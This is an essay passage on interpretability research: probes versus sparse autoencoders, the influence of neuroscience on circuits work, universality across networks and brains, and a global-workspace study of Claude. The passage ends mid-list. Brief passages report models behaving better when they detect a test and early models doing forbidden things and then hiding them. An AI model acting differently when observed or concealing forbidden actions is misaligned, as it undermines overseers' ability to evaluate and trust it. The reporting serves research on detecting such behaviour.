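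In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which is a single direction fitted to labelled examples, did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that weren't in its training data. Classifiers that used about 20 sparse-autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than those trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

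A defender of sparse coding can answer that the test favours probes, because someone already knew what to look for and had labels for it. Nobody would have trained a probe for base64 that decodes into readable text. The DeepMind team accepted that the features can be useful for exploration. But exploring the features can't reveal information that the dictionary has left out.

### Where laboratories stand in 2026

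In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They moved away from complete reverse engineering as their main goal, and recommended choosing problems where progress is measurable and trying the simplest method first. Under this approach researchers can still use sparse autoencoders, but only if they work better than a probe or simply reading what the model writes.

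In late 2025, OpenAI researchers instead trained small transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so that the circuits are simpler from the start. Bricken and colleagues had given up on forcing *activations*, rather than weights, to be sparse, so their counterexample doesn't directly apply. These models are inefficient to train, and nobody has shown that the approach works at the scale of a commercial model.

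Anthropic still uses features to examine new models before release, and reports some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, researchers compared the features active during safety tests at different stages of training. Features related to fake or suspicious content had grown stronger. When the researchers suppressed such representations, the model behaved badly somewhat more often in some of the tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on noticing the test.

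The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes rare episodes in which early versions of the model did something forbidden and then hid it. Features that Anthropic's researchers associate with concealment and manipulation were active at the time. This evidence depends on the features being labeled correctly, so it is weaker than the evidence from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which tested what a representation does by suppressing it.

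## What the circuits authors took from neuroscience and biology

Sparse coding reached language models indirectly, through statistics and computer science, but the circuits researchers took other ideas more directly from neuroscience and biology. In *Zoom In*, their 2020 introduction to circuits, Olah and colleagues named the biologists they were imitating and thanked neuroscientists who had criticized their work, so we can check what each borrowed idea did for them.

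### Cells, microscopes and motifs

*Zoom In* models its three claims, about features, circuits and universality, on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of an organism, and that cells form somewhat like crystals. Biologists still accept something close to the first two. Olah and colleagues call the third "horribly wrong", so it gave them a precedent for stating universality, their least supported claim, in a strong form.

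Olah and colleagues also used cell biology to explain why universality matters. If every species had cells with completely different organelles, biologists might study only the cells of a few important species. Without universality, interpretability researchers might likewise study only a few important models. At the other extreme, Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table" of visual features that recur in every model.

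*Zoom In* compares pictures of a network's features to early views through the microscope. By its account, scientists made little use of the microscope for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The paper uses this history to answer the complaint that interpretability is too qualitative to be scientific, pointing out that the discovery of cells was also qualitative. That is a fair reply to someone who accepts only benchmark scores, but it isn't much evidence that circuits research will succeed, because we mostly remember the drawings that led to discoveries.

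Schwann and Hooke are framing influences. Olah and colleagues would have analysed the curve detectors in the same way without them.

The term "motif" comes from systems biology, where researchers study networks of genes that switch each other on and off and call a recurring wiring pattern a circuit motif. Olah and colleagues use the word for patterns such as equivariance and "unioning over cases". According to their contributions statement, Gabriel Goh found the first of what they "now call motifs", the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialized. Nick Cammarata then took up the work and introduced the connection to systems biology, having learned about motifs from two acquaintances, so the name seems to have come after the first example.

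Systems biology also influenced the framing of circuits work, which borrowed the term "motif" but not the methods for studying motifs. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note on his blog, Olah explains that many classic methods assume a sparse graph, in which most possible connections are missing. Neurons in neighbouring layers of an artificial network usually all connect to one another, so every small wiring pattern occurs everywhere and counting the patterns is useless.

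Olah does describe one close match. In a genetic toggle switch, two genes each suppress the other and promote themselves, so whichever gets ahead stays on. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 resembles a toggle switch spread out over layers instead of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer multiplies a pathway's evidence by 1.5 and subtracts the other pathway's evidence:

$$L' = \max(0,\,1.5L-R),\qquad R' = \max(0,\,1.5R-L)$$

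If the evidence for a left-facing head starts at 1 and the evidence for a right-facing head at 0.8, they become 0.7 and 0.2 in the next layer and 0.85 and 0 in the one after, so a small initial lead decides the outcome. The parallel with genetics came later, since nobody needed genetics to find the dog-head circuit.

### Advice from neuroscientists

Neuroscience had more effect on the team's experiments. The team tested the curve detectors with photographs, drawn stimuli and tuning curves, all of which came from that field. Olah and colleagues also say that their seven arguments together seem to meet neuroscience's established standards of evidence for claims about what a neuron detects.

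The acknowledgements show where one of these methods came from. Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell, a vision scientist, for pushing them in 2019 "on not using tuning curves" and on the importance of families of neurons. The first phrase is ambiguous, but he was probably objecting that they had not used tuning curves, because the article published in March 2020 does use them. The rotation test follows both parts of his advice by plotting the responses of a family of ten neurons as an image turns. The group's later work on equivariance also depends on families of neurons.

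This is the best-documented practical influence of neuroscience on the early circuits work. A named person gave specific advice before publication, the advice matches a method in the article, and Olah and colleagues say it made their work much stronger. The influence doesn't extend to the three arguments based on weights, which a physiologist had no way to make.

Olah and colleagues also thank Nick Barry and Sophia Sanborn for "deep engagement" on possible connections with neuroscience. Bruno Olshausen, who helped introduce sparse coding, is one of ten people they thank for comments and support. They also presented the ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience, which is separate from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. So the team was in regular contact with neuroscientists, but the article doesn't say how most of them influenced the work.

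### Counting references

Of the 44 references in *Zoom In*, eight are about biology or neuroscience and none is about agency or goals. The eight are Hooke's book, Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper, Uri Alon's textbook on systems biology, three papers that compare artificial networks with the visual system, and two on cells that respond to shapes in area V4 of the macaque's visual cortex.

Biology accounts for 18% of the article's sources and agency for none, but these percentages don't measure how much the article relies on each source. Hubel and Wiesel's paper is only one entry, yet it represents the methods behind much of the evidence for curve detectors. The five papers on visual cortex support a short speculation that brains might contain the same features as networks, and the argument about InceptionV1 doesn't depend on them.

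The reference list also omits some of the article's sources. Schwann isn't among the 44 entries, although his claims gave the article its structure, because the authors couldn't trace the translation they were quoting. Wandell's advice has no entry because it wasn't a publication. The article cites no works on agency, but that doesn't show what its authors had read or why they wanted to understand networks.

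Even a perfect count for *Zoom In* would be a poor guide to the work on transformers or superposition. The transformer work drew mainly on linear algebra and earlier studies of attention, and the superposition work drew on compressed sensing and the study of linear networks.

### Olah's two notes from 2021

Olah wrote about the relation between the two fields twice in 2021, and the notes seem at first to disagree. In March he published *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which begins with the admission that he doesn't "know anything much about actual neuroscience". It lists six reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's:

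1. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, without noise or fatigue.
2. They have all the connections and also the strength of each one. Neuroscientists are still trying to map the connections.
3. Thanks to convolution, there are far fewer different neurons to study. The first area of human visual cortex has about 150 million neurons. Olah puts early vision in InceptionV1 at about 1,000, even on a broad definition.
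4. Feature visualization can show what causes a neuron to fire.
5. Researchers can delete a neuron, force it to activate or edit a single weight.
6. Everyone can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a physiologist soon loses access to a cell and nobody else can record from it.

The fourth advantage has not held up well, because Zimmermann and his colleagues found no benefit over photographs in experiments published later that year. The other five are facts about access, and later results haven't weakened them.

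The October note on biology is much more positive about comparing artificial networks to brains. Olah says he used to be "pretty skeptical" that the comparison was more than superficial. He changed his mind because his group kept finding things neuroscientists had already found. His latest example was a set of neurons in CLIP, a model trained on images and text, that resemble a famous discovery in the human brain.

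One note compares networks with brains, and the other compares the methods used to study them. The notes are compatible because networks and brains might contain similar features even though researchers can examine a network in ways that are impossible in a brain. In both notes, Olah stresses the importance of having the network's weights.

The October note is also useful evidence of how much the analogy influenced the work. If Olah doubted the analogy while he was making the discoveries that changed his mind, it can't have done much to produce them. On his account, the resemblances are later parallels. But he was recalling his own change of mind, and he warned that he might not stand by the note after more thought. His group had also been talking to neuroscientists since at least 2019, so its members may have noticed matches more quickly than mismatches.

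Most of the October note is about other parts of biology, and Olah often says where a comparison fails or needs care:

| In biology | In a network | Difference or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated body segments and symmetry | The same weights used in many places | People usually design the repetition, while evolution discovered it |
| Pleiotropy, in which one gene has several unrelated effects | Polysemantic neurons | None given; he only wonders if one could teach us about the other |
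| Convergent evolution, such as echolocation in bats and dolphins | Universality | Famous examples are abilities, while universality concerns internal parts |
| Competition between species for a niche | Similar circuits competing during training | He isn't sure this is the best analogy |
| Duplication of a genome, after which the copies diverge | A feature that splits into finer ones in larger models | Evolution starts from a copying event, and a larger network doesn't |

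Olah calls the comparisons "generative to think about", and they may be, but he doesn't report any result in the note that came from using one.

### The radio and the microprocessor

Borrowing methods from neuroscience makes sense only if those methods work. In two well-known critiques, Lazebnik (2002) asked whether biologists could understand a radio, and Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor. A neuroscientist's conference report, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), sums up the answer to both as "No". These machines are a good test because engineers already understand them, so we can tell when an explanation is wrong, whereas a plausible story about a brain may go unchallenged for years.

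A tiny network shows how standard methods can go wrong. Let *a* and *b* be inputs that are each 0 or 1, and let the output be

$$y=\max(0,\,a+b)-2\max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an experimenter measures a tuning curve for *a* while *b* varies at random. The average output is 0.5 whether *a* is 0 or 1, so the curve is flat and the output appears to ignore *a*. The same happens with *b*. Deleting the second neuron leaves the output correct for three of the four input combinations, which suggests that this neuron detects "both on" and that the rest of the network works without it. Both measurements are accurate, but neither shows that the network is comparing its inputs.

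Someone who can see the weights doesn't have this problem, because the formula gives the output for every input. This is the circuits researchers' best reply to the two critiques. Olah argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that anyone with all the weights and the rule for each neuron has, in principle, everything needed to reason through the network. An experimenter could also try all four combinations here, but with 100 on/off inputs there would be more than 10³⁰ combinations, while the weights might still fit on a page.

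But access to the weights answers the critics only where researchers have used the weights to develop an explanation and tested it. A person could have a microprocessor's complete wiring diagram without understanding what the chip computes, which is Marr's objection to Barlow again. The hand-written curve detectors come close to passing the radio test, since Olah had to understand the mechanism well enough to build it. Researchers have all the weights of a large language model and still can't explain most of what it does.

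### A keynote for neuroscientists

In 2026 Olah gave a keynote by video to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference that drew 1,366 people to Lisbon. He asked the organizers not to post a recording. According to the conference report, he began with his worries about AI, including alignment failures and hyper-authoritarian governments, and told the audience they had "two to three years" to influence AI's effects. He then described research on concepts and emotions inside language models and repeatedly asked neuroscientists to help.

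He gave them two reasons. Brains and language models both have neurons, so some of the same tools apply to both. Language models are also easier to study, so if researchers can't understand them, they probably can't understand the brain.

The attendee who wrote the report agreed with both points but didn't think the talk went over well. The audience applauded an openly antagonistic question, and people posted memes in the conference chat. The attendee thinks this is because neuroscience used to attract people who wanted to study any intelligent system, and many of them have since left for AI. Those who remain mostly want to understand animals and brains, so an easier system to study doesn't appeal to them much. This is one person's impression, but it suggests a practical limit on future borrowing. Circuits researchers can read neuroscience papers on their own, but they need interested neuroscientists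 to get advice like Wandell's.

### A global workspace in Claude

A few months later, researchers at Anthropic published their most ambitious use of neuroscience so far, which concerns global workspace theory. Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988 to explain why people can report and deliberately use only a small part of what their brains process. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts the circuits that control your breathing with a plan for where to go shopping.

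According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialized processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them, including those that produce speech. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes two signs of this process in the brain. One is ignition, in which activity jumps to a sustained state across many areas about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus that reaches awareness, while activity from a subliminal stimulus dies away. The other is limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on something else can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

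In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent of the global workspace in Claude, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked only whether information is available for report and reasoning, and took no position on whether the model has experiences.

They started with what the model could put into words. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, they calculated

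$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The method averages the effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final layer, at the same position or any later one, over 1,000 texts. Multiplying this average by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point. Suppose a change raises the score of "eight" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another, but raises "spider" by 1 in both. The averages are 0 and 1, so the method connects the change only with "spider".

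Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. They call the combinations of a few such directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. They then tested whether the J-space behaves as a workspace should:

| What the theory predicts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People can report the contents | The model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and researchers swap its direction for another item's | The new item was among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials |
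| People can control the contents | The model works out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence | The directions for "nine" and then "seven" became active |
| Reasoning uses the contents | Researchers swap an unspoken step, such as "spider" for "ant" in a question about legs | The answer changed to match in 70% of two-step questions |
| Many processes can use the same contents | Researchers swap "France" for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and make similar swaps for other topics | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
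| Automatic processing doesn't need the workspace | Researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model reads Spanish | The model named the language as French but went on writing in Spanish |
| Capacity is limited | The model reads a list of unrelated words | About six of the words were active at a time |

The result on reports follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a better test, using vectors for various concepts that were found without the lens. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

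The evidence for broadcasting is mixed. At normal strength, most swaps in the test of many processes failed, usually where the original concept's direction was already weak. The lens may explain some of these failures, since it has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token to write. The weights provide separate evidence, since MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-space directions roughly ten times as much as random ones.

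Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position. When they did this over a wide range of layers, performance on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. They suggest that a task could be defined as automatic for a language model if it doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, so experiments couldn't test it. The Spanish example avoids this problem because continuing a text in its own language seems automatic in the ordinary sense.

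Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, call the result a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop between areas, while information in a transformer goes through the layers once for each token. The theory predicts special workspace neurons with long connections, but the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. Nobody had shown ignition in the model when they wrote their first draft.

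Gurnee and colleagues then tested for ignition. They gave the model blends of two country names, in proportions ranging from all of one to all of the other. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions fairly smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other. This resembles ignition, but Gurnee and colleagues are unsure whether it matches the sharp competition that the theory describes in brains.

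Dehaene and Naccache aren't neutral, since the result supports their own theory and Anthropic invited their comments. But they also suggested a new experiment, based on a task from human memory research in which people have to avoid an answer that comes to mind automatically. Gurnee and colleagues adapted it by giving Claude a passage that implied France and asking it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it.

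Anthropic says in its introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the neuronal workspace model "inspired much of our work". It adds that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

The lens comes from interpretability. It refines an older method, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer. An earlier experiment had also swapped a hidden step in a chain of reasoning, replacing Texas with California. Global workspace theory suggested what to test once the lens existed, especially whether automatic tasks bypass the J-space, how much the J-space can hold and whether its contents switch on suddenly. The theory was therefore a working influence on those experiments, and a clearer one than anything in *Zoom In* except the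 stimulus tests and Wandell's advice. The name "global workspace" is a framing influence, and the measurements would still be valid if neuroscientists abandoned the theory.

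## Whether brains contain the features found in networks

Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues speculated that it might extend to brains. They wrote that if someone predicted a feature from a network and biologists then found it, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality.

Two units can respond to the same inputs and still detect different things. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would be highly correlated. Olah and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to characterize a feature carefully, then show that it forms in many models and that the weights that build it have the same structure each time. In 2020 they had much less evidence than this. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual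 network, and a couple of low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places. They didn't know whether these features were typical or exceptional.

### Networks that differ only in their random start

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested universality under the most favourable conditions they could, comparing five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four.

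With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by luck. They therefore repeated the search after randomly rotating the other model's layers, which mixes the neurons together but keeps the information. A neuron's score is its average advantage over this baseline:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron *j* of model *m*, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the same correlation after the rotation. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons scored above 0.5. The share was similar in another model, Pythia-160M, and about 4% in GPT-2 small. The threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues say, but the neurons above it usually had clear meanings. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another to medical texts. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports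 that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that deleting them significantly increases the loss.

Most neurons are not universal, even between near-identical models. Features might still be universal, because two models could represent the same features with different combinations of neurons, so that few individual neurons would match. In the one-layer models that Bricken and colleagues compared, sparse-autoencoder features matched better than neurons.

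### The same algorithm with different parts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, chose a task for which they could work out the whole algorithm. The simplest version is addition on a clock face with *n* hours. Networks learn to turn the numbers into angles, and they score each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* with terms proportional to

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{n}\Big)$$

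where *k* is a whole number, the frequency. On a seven-hour clock, 5 + 4 is 2. The answer 2 scores 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 3 scores 0.62 if *k* is 1 and −0.22 if *k* is 2. A network that uses *k* = 1 and one that uses *k* = 2 will both pick the right answer by the same method, but they calculate different quantities on the way.

Chughtai and colleagues extended this method to any finite group, a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Matrices replace the angles, and families of matrices replace the frequencies. Their small networks consistently learned the method, but which families a network used, how many, and the order in which it learned them varied with the random start.

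They therefore distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained models all learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which models share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They found compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. Models are likely to vary on a task with several equally good solutions, so the result may not carry over to image models. But one counterexample refutes strong universality as a general law. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that, if only the weak form holds, even a complete account of one model may not generalize to others.

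### Matching sparse-autoencoder features

To compare features instead of neurons, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on each model, but autoencoders can also learn different features from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared across seeds.

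Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more encouraging result from 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most of the features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, and many responded to fragments of words. As a group, these rare features still occupied much the same subspace in each autoencoder, although their individual directions differed. A failure to match features between two models may therefore come from the autoencoders.

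Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided matching features across models by training a single dictionary for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters and its own encoder and decoder. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders do. This is limited evidence for universality because the training explicitly rewarded the models for using the same features, and Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary can be learned. Their better evidence is that written descriptions of the shared features also fitted the activity of the individual models, which the training didn't directly reward. That test covered only the features with clear descriptions.

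Crosscoders, a related tool for comparing models, have the same problem. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that the usual training objective favours shared features over exclusive ones. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), a crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The paper takes this as a sign that the method overestimates shared structure. That may be right, but separately trained models could also represent the same feature along unrelated directions, because the axes of a residual stream are arbitrary.

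### Curves in area V4

V4 is an area of the monkey's visual cortex between the primary visual cortex and the temporal-lobe areas that contain face cells. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* describes how Pasupathy and Connor recorded from 109 V4 neurons while showing 366 shapes. Each neuron responded to very different shapes, but for most neurons those shapes had a similar piece of boundary in the same place. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* describes one of the neurons, which responds to shapes with a sharp outward curve at the top right.

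*Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* reports that V4 neurons can be selective for both the degree and the orientation of a curve. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are selective for the same two properties. In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, Tang, Song and colleagues (2020) found patches less than a millimetre across where neurons prefer curved contours to straight-edged ones, though neighbouring neurons varied a good deal.

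Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, compared the units of an image classifier directly with V4 neurons by testing the units as a physiologist would test cells. Many units were nearly as selective as exemplary V4 neurons for the curvature of a boundary, wherever the shape appeared.

The responses of V4 neurons to curves resemble those of InceptionV1's curve detectors, but only loosely. Many V4 neurons depend on where a curve lies on an object, while InceptionV1's detectors respond to curves in clocks, cups and car wheels alike. Nobody has read a curve-detecting algorithm from the connections into a V4 neuron, so the comparison covers only responses and can't show whether the circuits are similar.

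### One person in many pictures

In 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the human medial temporal lobe that each responded to one particular person across very different photographs. The researchers recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. One cell responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in costume, and to her written name. These cells resemble the high-level neurons that Barlow proposed.

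In 2021 Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP, a model trained on images and text. One responds to photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Gurnee and colleagues cite this work as a case of features reappearing in biological networks.

The resemblance is striking because a written name looks nothing like a face. But CLIP is trained to match pictures to captions, so it does better when it connects a thing's appearance with its name. People also learn names and faces together, so the match may show that both learned the same association without showing much about how either stores it. The evidence from people is also more limited, because researchers can show CLIP millions of images to find out what else activates a neuron but can show a patient only a small number.

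### An optimized stimulus for a mouse

Physiologists can train an artificial network to imitate a real neuron and calculate a gradient through the network, which they can't do through a brain. In 2019 Bashivan and colleagues used such a network to drive neurons in macaque V4, and Walker and colleagues did much the same in mouse visual cortex. Ponce and colleagues used an evolutionary search instead of a model of the neuron. They showed monkeys pictures from a generator network and kept the ones that made a cell fire most.

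Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, extended the mouse method, which its inventors call an inception loop:

1. On the first day, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of neurons with a microscope that detects calcium, which rises when a neuron fires.
2. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They then optimized one image to excite a chosen neuron as much as possible, and 20 more that were as different from each other as they could be while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum.
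3. On the second day, they showed the images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons.

Like the diversity term in feature visualization, making the images differ shows which changes a neuron tolerates. The 20 images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, a little below the prediction. To test whether any image resembling the best one would do as well, Ding and colleagues altered the best image in random directions, keeping these controls closer to it than the 20 images were. The controls produced only 55% of the response that the 20 images did.

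For many neurons, one part of the receptive field contained the same pattern in all the varied images, while the other part could contain any crop from a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested it by building new images, each with a fixed part and a textured part, and these produced 86% of the response to the varied images. Images made of texture alone produced 31%.

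About three quarters of the neurons preferred finer detail in the textured part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues say this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks. Before 2020, some neuroscientists had suggested to Olah's team that these detectors might also exist in brains.

This is better evidence than a search for a preselected feature would have been, because the researchers let the neurons determine the images and confirmed the two-part structure in living animals. The predictive networks were convolutional, which could have favoured network-like patterns, but networks with a different architecture produced similar images.

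The match isn't exact, though. In InceptionV1, both the fine and the coarse inputs to these detectors barely depend on orientation, while the fixed part of a mouse neuron's field requires a specific pattern. Ding and colleagues mention the parallel in their discussion, but they didn't directly compare the neurons with an image classifier.

The two kinds of detector may not do the same job either. In InceptionV1, high-low frequency detectors help to find the boundaries of objects. To see whether the mouse neurons could do this, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns. They ran this test on the predictive model, not in the animals. In the test, 99% of the neurons preferred images with a boundary. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency for 39% of the neurons, only in orientation for 22%, and in both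 for 38%. Many of the neurons seem to detect changes in texture more generally.

Calling this the successful prediction that Olah and colleagues had hoped for would be generous. A suggestion came before the mouse experiment, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it. The two groups also weren't wholly separate, since Sophia Sanborn, whom Olah and colleagues thanked for discussing connections with neuroscience, co-wrote the mouse paper.

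Ding and colleagues also used MICrONS, a dataset from another mouse that combines recordings of neurons with an electron-microscope map of their connections. Among 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the neuron that fed it. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that simple detectors combine into more tolerant ones. But it is a statistical tendency, with an average increase of 0.16 on their diversity index, against 0.14 for nearby unconnected pairs. Showing that the circuit is universal too would require finding separate groups of fine-detail and coarse-detail cells that feed opposite sides of a neuron's field, as they do in InceptionV1.

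### Induction heads and remembering a list

If people study a list of words and then recall it in any order, they tend to follow one word with another from nearby in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential account of human memory, explains this with a slowly changing context. When word *i* arrives, the context becomes

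$$t_i=\rho\,t_{i-1}+\beta\,t_i^{\text{in}}$$

where $t_i^{\text{in}}$ is what the word contributes, β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps its length at 1. The model stores each word with the context that existed just before it.

For the list "light, cat, table, water" with β = 0.7, ρ is about 0.71. In the simplest version of the model, "cat" has a strength of 0.7 in the context stored with "table", 0.5 in the context stored with "water", and 0 in the context stored with "light". Recalling "cat" therefore brings "table" to mind first, then "water". If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and the model recalls the list in order, much as an ideal induction head would.

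Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, showed that the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human memory resembles the kind of induction circuit that copies the position of an earlier match. In CMR, context plays the role of position.

Ji-An and colleagues then gave language models repeated random tokens and measured how much attention heads paid to tokens at various distances from the earlier match. Many induction heads favoured nearby tokens, especially later ones, as people do. They compared CMR with a bell curve that also has four adjustable parameters. For the 20 best induction heads across 12 models, the average error was 0.11 for CMR and 1.0 for the bell curve. The fitted values of β were in a similar range to those from human experiments.

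Fitting better than a bell curve is a weak test, and CMR also fitted some heads that aren't induction heads, including one that attends to earlier copies of the current token. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a head works like an induction circuit. However, deleting the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best reduced in-context learning more than deleting random heads in most of the models. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that another property of those heads could be responsible.

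The mechanisms also differ, since CMR updates its context one word at a time, while a transformer can process all positions in parallel. CMR is a model of behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show that any brain contains an induction circuit, although Ji-An and colleagues suggest where in the hippocampus one might look for its parts.

### Shared causes

Similar features could form because networks and brains face similar inputs and problems. Olshausen and Field's sparse-coding program, for example, learned edge detectors from photographs without being trained to classify them. This explanation is compatible with universality, which claims only that similar features form. But if the data produce the feature, a system with different data may not have it, and a match between a network and a brain is no evidence that they resemble each other in other respects.

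| Match | Possible shared cause | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors and V4 neurons | Most objects have curved outlines | Fair: similar selectivity, but many V4 neurons also depend on the curve's place on the object |
| CLIP neurons and human cells | Names and appearances go together | Suggestive: similar responses in a few well-known examples |
| High-low frequency detectors and mouse neurons | Texture often changes at an object's edge | Fair: well tested in mice, but not compared directly with a network |
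| Induction heads and human recall | What followed something before often follows it again | Good for patterns of behaviour, absent for neurons |

If the mouse neurons do share the feature, the result rules out one narrow version of this explanation, that high-low frequency detectors come only from blur in photographs. InceptionV1 could have learned its detectors because photographs often show a sharp object against a blurred background, but the mice didn't learn to see from photographs.

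A better way to separate the explanations is to vary the task and see which resemblances remain. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used the features of 23 networks, trained on different visual tasks, to predict how macaque neurons respond to natural images. Networks trained to classify what is in an image predicted V4 best, while the choice of task mattered less for the primary visual cortex. A network's resemblance to V4 therefore depends partly on what the network learns to do. Resemblance to the primary visual cortex seems to be weaker evidence that a network and a brain solve the same problem, because it depends less on the task.

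## What theories of agency and goals contributed

Theories of agency mattered to circuits researchers mostly as part of the reason for doing the research, whereas neuroscience gave them some of their experimental methods. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* says that the field is distinguished by its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks and its strong motivation towards safety. Theories of agency are relevant to that motivation because many safety researchers worry about AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

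### Olah's reasons for wanting interpretability

Olah was thinking about safety well before the circuits work began, and in 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and others. The best early record of his reasons is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published in November 2019, four months before *Zoom In*. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah called it "a pretty accurate description of my present views" in the comments.

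Hubinger lists four benefits that Olah expected from interpretability, with the most important first:

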